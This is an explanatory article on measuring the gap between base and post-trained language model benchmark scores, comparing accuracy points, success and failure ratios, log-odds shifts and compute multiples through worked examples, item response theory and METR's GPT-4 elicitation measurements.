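# How to express the gap between base and post-trained model performance: accuracy points, ratios, log-odds and compute multiples

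## What the gap is and why its units matter

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text (a "token"), given the text before it. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they run the model over a very large body of web pages, books and code, and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, to improve its predictions, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into the kind that answers questions in a chat window. They do this by training it further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks rate as good (reinforcement learning).

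A post-trained model usually scores higher on tests than the base model it came from, and the gap is the size of that gain. Researchers can express it in percentage points, as a ratio, as a change in the odds of success, or as the extra pretraining compute that would have produced the same improvement. Any of these works for reporting a finished result. The choice matters when someone uses the gap from one model to predict another model's score, because the prediction then depends on the unit.

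The tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Developers also test models that are still in training. A pretraining run can last months, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), the report on a language model for European languages, describes ordinary practice. The developers saved checkpoints at set intervals and scored them on a Polish and an English benchmark suite, using separate machines while training continued. A falling score usually indicated a fault in the training data.

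### Why a base model's score runs low

A base model continues text, and judging by what is on the web, a plausible continuation of an exam question is another exam question. The model may also give the right answer in a form that the scoring program does not recognise, or keep writing after the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this the "generation gap" in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*. They also found that base models' accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests correlated only weakly with the same models' scores, after instruction tuning, on HealthBench, a benchmark of open-ended medical questions.

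Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through post-training, better prompts or tools. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, separates two kinds of failure in its elicitation guidelines. "Spurious" failures, such as ignoring a simple format or submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left, go away after a little training or a bug fix, and the same fix works on nearly every task. "Real" failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a tricky technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR calls these categories informed guesses and had not tested them experimentally. Still, they explain why a low base score is ambiguous, since it combines failures caused by missing ability with failures that better elicitation could fix.

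Post-training can have a large effect. METR (2024) tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing faulty servers and building a small web server, using the same simple program for taking actions. The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points), and the post-trained release of June 2023 succeeded on 30% (±6 points). METR then added better tools and a second model to choose among candidate actions. This raised the score to 38%, but the further increase was not statistically significant.

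The 5% should be interpreted with caution, because a gap depends partly on how hard someone tried to get a good score from the base model. METR gave the base model a prompt with a few demonstrations but spent only a day or two on it, and thought that more work would probably have raised the score and narrowed the gap.

The gap also depends on the post-trained model. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes how the developers of OLMoE Instruct, an open model, raised its average on their post-training tests from 35 to 48 between two versions while leaving most of the pretraining alone. The gap for more or less the same base model was therefore 13 points wider under the newer recipe. *Before They Can Solve* (2026), which tries to predict the coding scores of released models from their base checkpoints, has to name the exact release in each pair because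 several model families had shipped more than one. Asking whether the gap stays the same from one checkpoint to the next only makes sense if the post-training recipe and the way of prompting the base model also stay the same.

People disagree about whether post-training mostly draws out behaviour already latent in the base model or teaches it new skills. Interconnects holds the first view but grants that post-training can teach new skills. The answer has some bearing on the choice of units. If post-training mainly repairs failures of form that every checkpoint shares, one could reasonably hope that the gap carries over from one checkpoint to another. If it teaches new skills, the gain may well depend on what a given checkpoint already knows, and there is less reason to expect a simple rule.

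### Why anyone carries a gap over

Developers of the largest models want to know what a model will be able to do before they finish making it. OpenAI's first safety framework (2023), as quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, promised tests during a training run at every doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, still provides for tests during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a risk report every three to six months, which also covers certain models used only internally.

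OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the company's model Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, which calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. A developer who can measure the capability only in the finished model finds out after the development that those safeguards should have covered.

The direct method is to post-train every checkpoint of interest and test the results. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a three-month pretraining run on 11.8 trillion tokens. The developers fine-tuned 23 checkpoints on a mix of 6.3 billion tokens, going through the mix twice for 13 of them and once for the other 10. This took about 228 billion tokens, or only 2% of the pretraining total. But it was a light version of post-training, with no reinforcement learning, and the developers left the full version to a later release. Running a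 full recipe at every checkpoint would presumably take a good deal more compute and staff time, and cause longer delays.

A shortcut is to post-train one early checkpoint (or use last year's model), measure the gap, and apply it to every later base score. METR describes its measured gains as a basis for "very approximate estimates of performance after more elicitation". Its example protocol also adds a safety margin for improvements made after the test by the developer or by someone who has stolen the weights.

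Some evidence suggests that the gains from one post-training run can help predict the gains from another. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) took base models that already had several post-trained versions and tested ways to predict which problems a further run would improve. The gains of one existing version, from another family of runs, correlated with the new run's gains at 0.37 on one base model and 0.28 on a second. The best signal from the base model alone reached 0.28 and 0.16. These figures use separate base-model samples for the two runs; with shared samples, the correlations are higher. The correlations are modest and concern which problems improve when the base model stays the same. Applying a gap to a later checkpoint requires a stronger assumption, because the base model has changed.

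### One gap, three predictions

In a hypothetical example, an early checkpoint scores 20% as a base model and 50% after post-training. A later checkpoint from the same run scores 60% as a base model. What will it score after the same post-training?

The early gap was 30 percentage points. Adding 30 to 60 gives 90%.

The early gap was also a factor of 2.5. Multiplying a base score of 60% by 2.5 gives 150%, which is impossible, and any base score above 40% would also give a result over 100%.

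The third answer uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a score of 50% gives odds of 1, so post-training multiplied the odds by four. The later checkpoint starts at 60%, which gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying those by four would give odds of 6, which is a score of 6/7, or about 86%.

All three calculations use the same data and are arithmetically correct, but each assumes that something different stays fixed as the model improves. The four-point difference between 90% and 86% matters if a policy calls for extra safeguards at 88%, because the choice of units then determines whether the developer acts. The two predictions also imply failure rates of 10% and 14%, and the second is more than a third higher than the first.

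The choice of units affects predictions of a model's score after post-training, but not predictions of how models will rank. Li and colleagues only want to know which of several base models will be best after post-training, and converting all the scores to another increasing scale does not change their ranking.

The example also assumes that guessing scores 0% and that 100% is attainable, but many benchmarks don't fit these assumptions. With four options per question, random guessing scores 25% on average, which is called the chance level. A base model that scored 20% on such a test would be doing worse than guessing, most likely because some of its outputs named no option. The highest attainable score, called the ceiling, can be below 100% because some tasks have faulty automatic scoring, ambiguous instructions or missing files, all of which appear in METR's list of task bugs. If the answer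 key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, so a predicted score of 90% is 5 points below the ceiling rather than 10.

### The question in formal terms

All of these calculations have the same form. Write $b$ for the base score and $a$ for the score after post-training, both as fractions between 0 and 1. Choose an increasing function $g$, and define the gap on that scale as $g(a) - g(b)$. Now let $t$ stand for the task and $k$ for the checkpoint. The gap is constant on the scale $g$ if there is a single number $c$ such that

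$$g(a_{t,k}) - g(b_{t,k}) = c \quad \text{for every task } t \text{ and checkpoint } k.$$

If that holds, one measurement of $c$ is enough to predict every other post-trained score from its base score: $a = g^{-1}(g(b) + c)$. The four scales are four choices of $g$:

- The accuracy difference is the post-trained score minus the base score in percentage points, with $g(p) = p$.
- The ratio is the post-trained score divided by the base score, with $g(p) = \ln p$, because equal ratios are equal differences between logarithms.
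- The log-odds shift is the change in $g(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that the fourfold rise in odds above is a shift of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.
- The compute-equivalent gain (CEG), a unit that Eli and Joel's *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* takes over from an earlier report by other researchers, is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to rise to match the post-trained score, with $g(p)$ the logarithm of the compute at which base models score $p$.

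The invented example cannot be used to predict the CEG, because its three scores do not show how base scores rise with compute. That relationship differs between benchmarks, so here $g$ differs from task to task.

The same gain can look larger or smaller depending on the unit. In METR's GPT-4 result, the score rose from 5% to 30%, which is 25 points using the rounded scores (METR reports 26), a sixfold increase in the score, or roughly an eightfold increase in the odds. METR also compared this gain with the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent, which resembles a compute multiple.

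The function has to be fixed before anyone looks at the results, or the question becomes trivial. Suppose the later checkpoint in the example scores 70% after post-training, which none of the three predictions allowed for. We can still invent an increasing scale that assigns 0 to a score of 20%, 1 to 50%, 1.5 to 60% and 2.5 to 70%, so that both gaps equal 1. For a single benchmark, such a scale exists for any number of checkpoints, provided that post-training raises every score and keeps the checkpoints in the same order. A scale chosen after the fact to make the gap constant is therefore no help in predicting the next checkpoint.

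If the gap is constant on any increasing scale, a checkpoint that leads before post-training must also lead after it. A reversal too large to be noise would therefore rule out a constant gap on every such scale, for that benchmark and recipe. Reports so far are mixed. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) found that its models kept the same order after the same light fine-tuning, while *No Second Run* found reversals, though it used different benchmarks before and after.

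The formula also combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first, constancy across checkpoints, is that the gap on a given benchmark stays the same as pretraining proceeds. A developer needs this to be true to apply an early measurement later in the same run. The second, constancy across tasks, is that the gap for a given checkpoint is the same on different benchmarks. METR relied on a weak form of the second claim when it hoped that gains on its general task set would give some evidence about gains on tests of dangerous capabilities.

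The gap can stay constant during training without being the same across benchmarks, and the reverse is also possible. Post-training might quadruple the odds of success on mathematics problems at every checkpoint but barely change the odds on trivia questions. A developer could then use each benchmark's gap to predict results at later checkpoints, but could not use one benchmark's gap for the other. Or the gap might be equal on all benchmarks at each checkpoint but grow steadily during training, so an earlier measurement would be out of date for every benchmark. Constancy across benchmarks seems harder to achieve. Successive checkpoints are tested on the same questions, with the same chance level and ceiling, whereas two benchmarks can differ in both, so equal gaps in raw scores may not mean equal gains in ability.

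## Accuracy differences and ratios

The accuracy difference and the ratio both compare the post-trained score $a$ directly with the base score $b$. Dividing the error rates instead gives the failure ratio, $(1-a)/(1-b)$, so $a/b$ needs a fuller name, the success ratio. A failure ratio of 0.6 means that the post-trained model makes 60% as many errors as the base model, so post-training removed 40% of them. In general, the share of remaining errors removed is

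$$1 - \frac{1-a}{1-b} = \frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

The early checkpoint in the example above, which went from 20% to 50% accuracy, has a failure ratio of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so post-training reduced its errors by 37.5%. This is a net figure, since post-training can also cause errors that the base model did not make.

Medical researchers have long used the same quantities to compare treated and untreated patients, and have worked out much of how they behave. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers of clinical trials, call the first two the risk difference and the risk ratio. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) calls the failure ratio the "survival ratio".

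A constant failure ratio predicts a much lower score for the later checkpoint in that example, which scored 60% as a base model. If post-training again leaves 62.5% of the errors in place, the error rate falls from 40% to 25% and the score is 75%. From the same early measurement, the constant difference gave 90% and the constant odds ratio gave 86%.

The difference and the success ratio also cannot both be constant when base scores vary, as a later chapter of Cochrane's handbook points out. If the difference is always $d$ and the ratio is always $r$, with $r$ above 1, then the base score $b$ must always equal $d/(r-1)$.

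### How the two ratios can disagree

Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, give a small invented example in which one success rate rises from 70% to 90% and another from 20% to 30%. If these were base and post-trained scores on two benchmarks, the answer to "which gained more?" would depend on the measure:

| Measure | 70% to 90% | 20% to 30% | Larger gain |
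|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 20 points | 10 points | 70% to 90% |
| Success ratio | 1.29 | 1.50 | 20% to 30% |
| Failure ratio (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.875 | 70% to 90% |
| Share of errors removed | 67% | 12.5% | 70% to 90% |

The disagreement comes entirely from whether one counts successes or failures. The accuracy difference doesn't have this problem, because swapping successes for failures only changes its sign.

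Shannin and Brumback also prove that when the two ratios agree about which gain is larger, the difference and the odds ratio agree with them. For the difference, this follows from writing it in terms of the success ratio $r$ and the failure ratio $f$:

$$a - b = \frac{(r-1)(1-f)}{r-f}.$$

For any gain, the right-hand side goes up when $r$ rises and when $f$ falls. The benchmark with both the higher success ratio and the lower failure ratio must therefore have the larger gain in points.

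They calculate that the two ratios disagree one time in six if all four rates are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Half of those random cases pair a rise with a fall, and then the ratios cannot disagree. When both changes are rises, as is usual with post-training, the ratios disagree one time in three. Real benchmark scores are not uniform random numbers, so this is only a rough indication that the problem is common.

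Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used raw percentage points "for simplicity" when it compared the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It granted that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than going from 50% to 55%, though both are gains of 5 points. The gain from 50% is larger by the success ratio (1.10 against 1.06). The gain from 90% is larger by the failure ratio, in line with Epoch's intuition, because it halves the errors while the gain from 50% removes a tenth of them.

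When accuracy is close to 100%, only the ratio of failure rates shows much of a gap between models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) ran models up to a million times on variations of a school mathematics problem. On one template, an OpenAI open model failed 0.0254% of the time and a Qwen mathematics model 0.0614%. The second rate is about 2.4 times the first, but the models' accuracies differ by less than 0.04 points.

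*Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) revisits a principled reason for preferring one ratio, which the biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed for medicine in 1958. A constant success ratio can predict rates above 100%, so for a treatment that makes an outcome more common, Sheps would use the ratio of the rates at which the outcome fails to occur. In post-training, this is the failure ratio. It cannot predict an accuracy above 100%, because it only removes a fraction of the remaining errors.

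*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) adds a mechanism. Suppose that post-training works like a switch that turns some failures into successes, that it never breaks a success, and that each failure has the same chance $s$ of being one that it fixes. Then

$$a = b + s(1-b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1-a}{1-b} = 1 - s,$$

and the failure ratio is the same at every base score. This is a fairly good description of a "spurious" failure in METR's sense, such as an unreadable answer format, if format trouble is equally common among easy and hard questions.

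It describes the rest poorly. A format fix is presumably less likely to work on hard questions, so $s$ would fall as the remaining questions get harder. Post-training also seems to turn some successes into failures. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) found that, given many attempts per task, the larger base models frequently solved more tasks at least once than their post-trained versions did. Advice from medicine is also divided on which outcome to count. Higgins and colleagues suggest counting the rarer one, which for a base model that scores 5% means successes.

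### Chance level, ceiling and graders

The previous section noted that guessing lifts the lowest scores and that faulty questions cap the highest ones. A simple model shows what this does to a gap. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the others, that guessing succeeds with probability $c$, and that the highest attainable score is $u$. Its expected score is then

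$$\text{score} = c + (u-c)\,k.$$

Every difference in $k$ is therefore multiplied by $u-c$. On a four-option test whose answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, this factor is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so a 20-point gain in knowledge appears as 14 points. The same gain appears as 20 points on a test with free-form answers and a perfect key. Adding or comparing points across benchmarks thus treats equal improvements as different. Within a single benchmark, the factor is the same for each checkpoint, so it does not by itself make a constant gain look variable.

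Guessing and errors in the answer key affect the two ratios differently. Suppose a model knows the answers to 10% of the questions before post-training and 30% after, a ratio of 3. On a four-option test with a perfect key, its score rises from 32.5% to 47.5%, so the success ratio drops to 1.46. The failure ratio stays at 0.78, because guessing reduces both models' errors by the same proportion. With a faulty key and no guessing, the success ratio stays correct while the failure ratio moves towards 1. The success ratio is therefore safer on a test with a low chance level and a doubtful key, and the failure ratio is safer on a multiple-choice test with a reliable key. This holds only if the models guess when they don't know the answer, which base models do not always do.

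Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain corrects for the ceiling. This gives $(a-b)/(u-b)$, where $b$ is the base model's accuracy, $a$ is the post-trained model's accuracy and $u$ is the ceiling. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a similar measure for interpretability probes, which are small models trained to read information out of a language model's internal state. It expresses each probe's score as a share of the distance between a floor and a ceiling. Where no estimate of the ceiling is available, it uses 1, which can only understate a positive result. Assuming a ceiling of 100% can understate benchmark gains in the same way. A rise from 80% to 90% removes half of all errors, but two-thirds of the removable errors if the ceiling is 95%.

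Imperfect grading compresses gaps in the same way. Accepting some wrong answers raises the lowest expected score above zero, as guessing does, and rejecting some right ones lowers the highest expected score below 100%. For example, *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, reports scores from both human graders and a language model called Sol for two base models and their post-trained versions. The gap was 32.4 points under human grading and 20.4 points under Sol in one model family, and 37.8 and 26.6 in the other.

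The ratios changed more than the differences did. The humans gave the two base models 2.5% and 2.7%, and Sol gave them 7.5% and 7.9%. Adding the gaps to these scores gives success ratios of at least 13 under human grading and at most about 4.5 under Sol. Sol's leniency towards the base models, about five points, accounts for most of the drop in the ratios. The base and post-trained models also had different prompts and output limits, so post-training may not explain the whole gap under either grader.

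### The mix of easy and hard questions

A benchmark score is an average over questions, so the gap in points is the average of the gaps on the individual questions:

$$a - b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i).$$

Here $b_i$ and $a_i$ are the two models' chances of success on question $i$. The formula implies that the size of the gap depends partly on which questions were chosen.

The same post-training can produce different accuracy gains on benchmarks with different mixes of question difficulty. Suppose it raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on easy questions, from 40% to 75% on medium ones, and from 2% to 8% on hard ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, the gain is about 15 points. If 80% of the questions are medium and the rest are split evenly between easy and hard, the gain is about 29 points. If only 10% are medium and the rest are again split evenly, it is about 8 points.

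This also matters for checkpoints of the same run. As pretraining continues, questions that were hard for the base model become medium and then easy. Even if post-training always had the same effect on questions of a given difficulty, the gap in points on a fixed benchmark would tend to grow and later shrink, so an early measurement would overestimate or underestimate the later gap.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* supports the idea that the gain on a task depends on the base model's success rate. After post-training, success rates on individual tasks clustered near 0 and 1, with fewer in between. For the smallest models, post-training instead reduced the share of tasks that the model never solved. The gap on the same mix of questions could therefore differ between small and large models.

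*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how unevenly real benchmarks spread their questions across difficulty. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question in 25 popular benchmarks from the results of many models, then compared each benchmark with an even spread from its easiest question to its hardest. In 10 of the 25, the questions would have to move by an average of at least 10% of the full range to match the even spread. Sun and colleagues propose the even spread as a neutral default when nobody has said which difficulties matter, and don't claim that it is the correct one.

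A benchmark can also have stretches of difficulty with no questions in them. AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that many developers use to track reinforcement learning, has five such stretches, which together cover half of its difficulty range. An improvement that falls entirely within one of them leaves the score unchanged, even if the test is repeated. A gap of zero points can therefore hide a real gain, although such a narrow improvement is a worst case.

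Selecting questions by how models perform on them changes the mix of questions, sometimes a great deal. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested six models on questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. All six answered 44.86% of the questions correctly, and none answered another 8.19% correctly. Those questions don't contribute to the accuracy difference between any two models, so removing them would multiply every such difference by 2.1. The paper warns that this kind of selection can alter the range of difficulty.

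### METR's measurement of GPT-4

METR's March 2024 experiment, introduced in the previous section, is an early measurement of the gap on agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. The models are now old, but the experiment is useful because METR published both scores, their uncertainty and the make-up of the task set.

The 195 tasks came from 12 families. METR ran each task three times in families with fewer than ten tasks, which also tripled the weight of those families. Even so, question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the total weight, which METR acknowledged was too much. The other families covered programming, server repair, cybersecurity and a machine-learning experiment. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, beyond which more tokens no longer improved the scores.

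The scores of 5% (±2) for the base model and 30% (±6) for the June 2023 release come from a basic agent that could run Unix shell and Python commands. METR then switched the agent to OpenAI's chat format, added tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning, and finally had it propose eight actions at each step, from which a separate model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked the best. These changes produced the statistically insignificant rise to 38% (±6). All margins are 95% intervals from resampling the tasks.

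The following figures are arithmetic on the rounded scores (hence 25 points rather than METR's 26), and include the log-odds shift that the next section explains:

| Scale | Post-training (5% to 30%) | METR's improvements (30% to 38%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 25 points | 8 points |
| Success ratio | 6 | 1.27 |
| Share of errors removed | 26% | 11% |
| Log-odds shift | 2.1 | 0.36 |

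OpenAI's post-training improved performance more than METR's later work on every scale, but how much more depends on the scale. OpenAI's gain was about three times as large in accuracy points, nearly six times as large in log-odds, and a little over twice as large by the share of errors removed.

Uncertainty in the base score affects the ratio much more than the difference. If the true base score was 3%, the success ratio is 10 and the difference is 27 points. If it was 7%, the ratio is about 4.3 and the difference is 23 points. For a later base model that scores 10%, adding the difference gives a predicted post-trained score of 33% to 37%, while multiplying by the ratio gives 43% to 100%. The larger source of error for the difference is the margin on the post-trained score, which moves it between 19 and 31 points.

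METR gave reasons why its estimates could be too high or too low. It picked tasks whose difficulty it expected to be informative for its agents, and it kept some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded on at least one task. It warned that the task set may therefore inflate differences between agents in this range of ability, compared with a set whose difficulty was spread more evenly. The estimates could also be too low. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it thought dangerous capabilities might have more room for easy gains than the tasks it used.

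METR found that the gain from elicitation was about the same size as the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, so one could express the elicitation gap "in units of 'GPTs'", where one unit is the step between those two models. METR cautioned that this would understate the gap because it had tuned its agents mainly for GPT-4. With equal effort, GPT-3.5 would probably have done better, which would make the unit smaller and the number of units larger.

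If a task set exaggerates differences in this range, it should exaggerate both the gap and the unit, so using such a unit should cancel some of the distortion. It wouldn't cancel all of it, because the gap and the unit cover different ranges of scores. One GPT is also a very coarse unit, and nobody can say what half of one is without models in between. Compute multiples, covered in a later section, are a finer version of the same idea.

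### The case for percentage points

Percentage points are still widely used. *OpenDataArena* (2025), which compares post-training datasets by fine-tuning base models on them, defines a dataset's value as the fine-tuned score minus the base score. It reports that a weaker base model, Llama 3.1, could show large gains and still score below the stronger Qwen2.5, and attributes this to the weaker model's larger "growth space". That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 had both high final scores and large gains.

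The most obvious advantage of accuracy points is that people understand them. A gain of 25 points means 25 more successes per 100 tasks, which is often what someone needs to know when deciding whether a model is useful or dangerous enough to act on. A ratio alone doesn't provide this information, since a sixfold increase could be a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% or from 15% to 90%.

A difference can also be calculated for every pair of scores, whereas the success ratio is undefined when the base model solves nothing. Higgins and colleagues describe the usual fix, which is to add half a success and half a failure to each group (here, each model) before dividing. The result then depends on the size of the benchmark. For a rise from 0% to 20%, the adjusted ratio is 20.5/0.5 = 41 with 100 questions and 200.5/0.5 = 401 with 1,000. This is a practical problem because base models often score near zero on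 difficult agent tasks.

Finally, the accuracy gain on a whole benchmark equals the average of the gains on its parts, weighted by size, so a developer can break a gap in points down by topic or difficulty and add the pieces up again. Suppose that half of a benchmark goes from 10% to 40% and the other half from 50% to 60%. The gains of 30 and 10 points average 20, which matches the whole benchmark's rise from 30% to 50%. The success ratios of the halves are 4 and 1.2, which average 2.6, but the ratio for the whole benchmark is 1.67. Log-odds shifts don't average to the overall shift either.

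The gap in points can't be constant across all base scores either. Adding 30 points to a base score of 80% gives 110%, which is impossible. A constant success ratio has the same problem, but it fails at a lower base score. Any regression that treats the gain as a fixed number of points also fails at high base scores.

Developers can publish both scores alongside their preferred measure with no extra work. Readers can then compute the difference, the ratio or the change in log-odds themselves, but they can't recover the scores from a difference or ratio alone. In *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*, Shannin and Brumback (2022) mainly recommend that medical researchers report the underlying rates. They cite a survey of 222 papers in which 35% did not report these rates anywhere.

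## Log-odds shifts

For a base score $b$ and a post-trained score $a$, the log-odds shift is

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Scores of 73%, 88% and 95% have log-odds of about 1, 2 and 3, and scores of 27%, 12% and 5% have about −1, −2 and −3. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so adding a constant to the log-odds of any score between 0% and 100% gives another score in that range. A constant gain in points or a constant success ratio can push a score above 100%.

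The shift also combines the two ratios from the previous section, because the odds ratio is the success ratio divided by the failure ratio:

$$\frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)} = \frac{a/b}{(1-a)/(1-b)}.$$

For the early checkpoint that went from 20% to 50%, the success ratio is 2.5 and the failure ratio is 0.625, so the odds ratio is 2.5/0.625, or 4. At very low scores the failure ratio stays close to 1, so the log-odds shift is almost the logarithm of the success ratio. At very high scores the shift depends almost entirely on the failure ratio. Going from 1% to 2%, which doubles the successes, and going from 98% to 99%, which halves the failures, are both shifts of 0.70. Counting failures instead of successes changes the sign of the shift but not its size.

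A fixed shift produces very different gains in points at different base scores. This is what quadrupling the odds (a shift of 1.39) does:

| Base score | Post-trained score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.9 |
| 20% | 50% | 30 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 60% | 86% | 26 |
| 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 |
| 99% | 99.75% | 0.75 |

A small log-odds shift $\delta$ raises accuracy by roughly $b(1-b)\delta$, which is largest at $b = 50\%$. This fits the intuition that 5 points are worth more near the top. Epoch's two examples, 50% to 55% and 90% to 95%, are shifts of 0.20 and 0.75. But many other S-shaped curves also make gains small at both ends, so a better reason for choosing log-odds has to come from a model of how questions get answered.

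### Ability and difficulty

That model is item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In its simplest form, each test-taker has an ability $\theta$, each question $j$ has a difficulty $d_j$, and the chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of the difference between them:

$$p_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-d_j)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \theta - d_j.$$

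If ability rises by $\delta$, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by $\delta$ on every question, whatever its difficulty. For example, a model with ability 0 has an 88%, 50% and 12% chance of correctly answering questions of difficulty −2, 0 and 2. If its ability rises by 1.39, the chances become 97%, 80% and 35%, so the same log-odds shift adds 9, 30 and 23 points.

This describes post-training only if $\theta$ is the sole difference between the base and post-trained models. Some improvements don't meet that condition. The format fix in the previous section, for example, corrects every failure with the same probability, so the failure ratio is constant across base scores but the log-odds shift is not. A failure ratio of 0.625 is a log-odds shift of 1.39 for a base score of 20% and only 0.69 for one of 60%. The log-odds shift is therefore the natural unit for a general rise in ability,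 and the failure ratio is the natural unit for a repair that works equally often on easy and hard questions.

Questions can also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a version of the model that gives each question a slope $\alpha_j$ as well as a difficulty:

$$\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \alpha_j(\theta-d_j).$$

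A rise of $\delta$ in ability now raises the log-odds of a correct answer to question $j$ by $\alpha_j\delta$. The shift is four times as large for a question with a slope of 2 as for one with a slope of 0.5, so the same gain in ability gives the same log-odds shift only on questions with equal slopes. A very low slope often indicates a bad question. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of their low-slope questions had the wrong answer marked as correct.

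### Correcting for chance and ceiling

The logistic curve runs from 0% to 100%, so scores need correcting when the chance level $c$ is above 0% or the ceiling $u$ is below 100%. The previous section's formula, $p = c + (u-c)k$, relates the score $p$ to the share $k$ of questions the model knows. Solving it for $k$ and taking the log-odds gives the corrected value:

$$\ln\frac{k}{1-k} = \ln\frac{p-c}{u-p}.$$

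Suppose post-training raises the score on a four-option test from 30% to 60%. Without the correction, the odds go from 0.43 to 1.5, a log-odds shift of 1.25. With $c$ = 25% and $u$ = 100%, the corrected odds go from 0.05/0.70 = 0.071 to 0.35/0.40 = 0.875. This shift is 2.51, twice as large, because a score of 30% is only 5 points above guessing.

The correction also changes predicted scores. If a later base checkpoint scores 50%, a constant uncorrected shift of 1.25 predicts 78% after post-training, and a constant corrected shift of 2.51 predicts 89%.

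The ceiling matters more when scores are close to it. On a test with free-form answers, a rise from 80% to 90% is a shift of 0.81 if a perfect score is possible and 1.22 if the ceiling is 95%. For the rise from 30% to 60%, lowering the ceiling to 95% changes the corrected shift only from 2.51 to 2.56.

Corrected log-odds are very sensitive to noise near the chance level. On a 400-question test, the standard error of a 30% score is about 2.3 points. If the true base score in the example is 28%, the corrected shift is 3.04, and if it is 32%, the shift is 2.14. The uncorrected shift changes only from 1.35 to 1.16. A base score below 25% has no corrected log-odds, because $p-c$ is negative.

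The chance level can also be wrong. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies the same correction for guessing to scores from a public leaderboard of open models. The leaderboard's software picks the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so every model answers every question, and one divided by the number of options is a reasonable guessing rate. A base model that has to write out its answer may sometimes name no option. If it names one on only 60% of the questions it doesn't know, its chance level is 15%. A post-trained model that always answers still has a chance level of 25%. With these separate chance levels, the corrected shift for a rise in accuracy from 30% to 60% is 1.41 instead of 2.51, because part of the apparent gain in knowledge was the base model failing to guess.

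### Why the log-odds of an average mislead

The argument so far applies to single questions or to benchmarks whose questions are all equally hard. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so taking the log-odds of the overall score, as developers usually do, can badly understate the gain.

Suppose a base model's log-odds of a correct answer are +3 on half the questions in a benchmark and −3 on the other half. It answers 95.3% of the first half correctly and 4.7% of the second, for an overall score of 50%, or log-odds of 0. Post-training then raises the log-odds on every question by 2. Accuracy rises to 99.3% on the easy half (log-odds of +5) and 26.9% on the hard half (−1), and the overall score rises to 63.1%. The log-odds of the overall score have risen by 0.54, only about a quarter of the shift on each question.

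The average of the questions' log-odds did rise from 0 to 2. The trouble is that the log-odds of an average score differ from the average of the log-odds, because the conversion isn't a straight line. Statisticians say that the odds ratio is "non-collapsible". For a small, equal rise in every question's log-odds, the fraction that shows up in the log-odds of the overall score $P$ is

$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_j)}{P(1-P)},$$

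where $\operatorname{Var}(p_j)$ is the variance of the success rates across questions. When all questions are equally hard the variance is zero and the whole rise shows up. In the example, the fraction starts at only 18% and grows as the hard questions come within reach.

Predictions go wrong because this fraction changes. Suppose further pretraining raises the base model's ability by 2, so that a later checkpoint scores 63.1%, and post-training again adds 2 to the log-odds of every question. The post-trained model now scores 86.5%. The apparent shift for the whole benchmark is 1.32, more than double the earlier 0.54, even though the shift on each question is the same. Carrying over the earlier shift would have predicted a score of 74.5%, which is 12 points too low.

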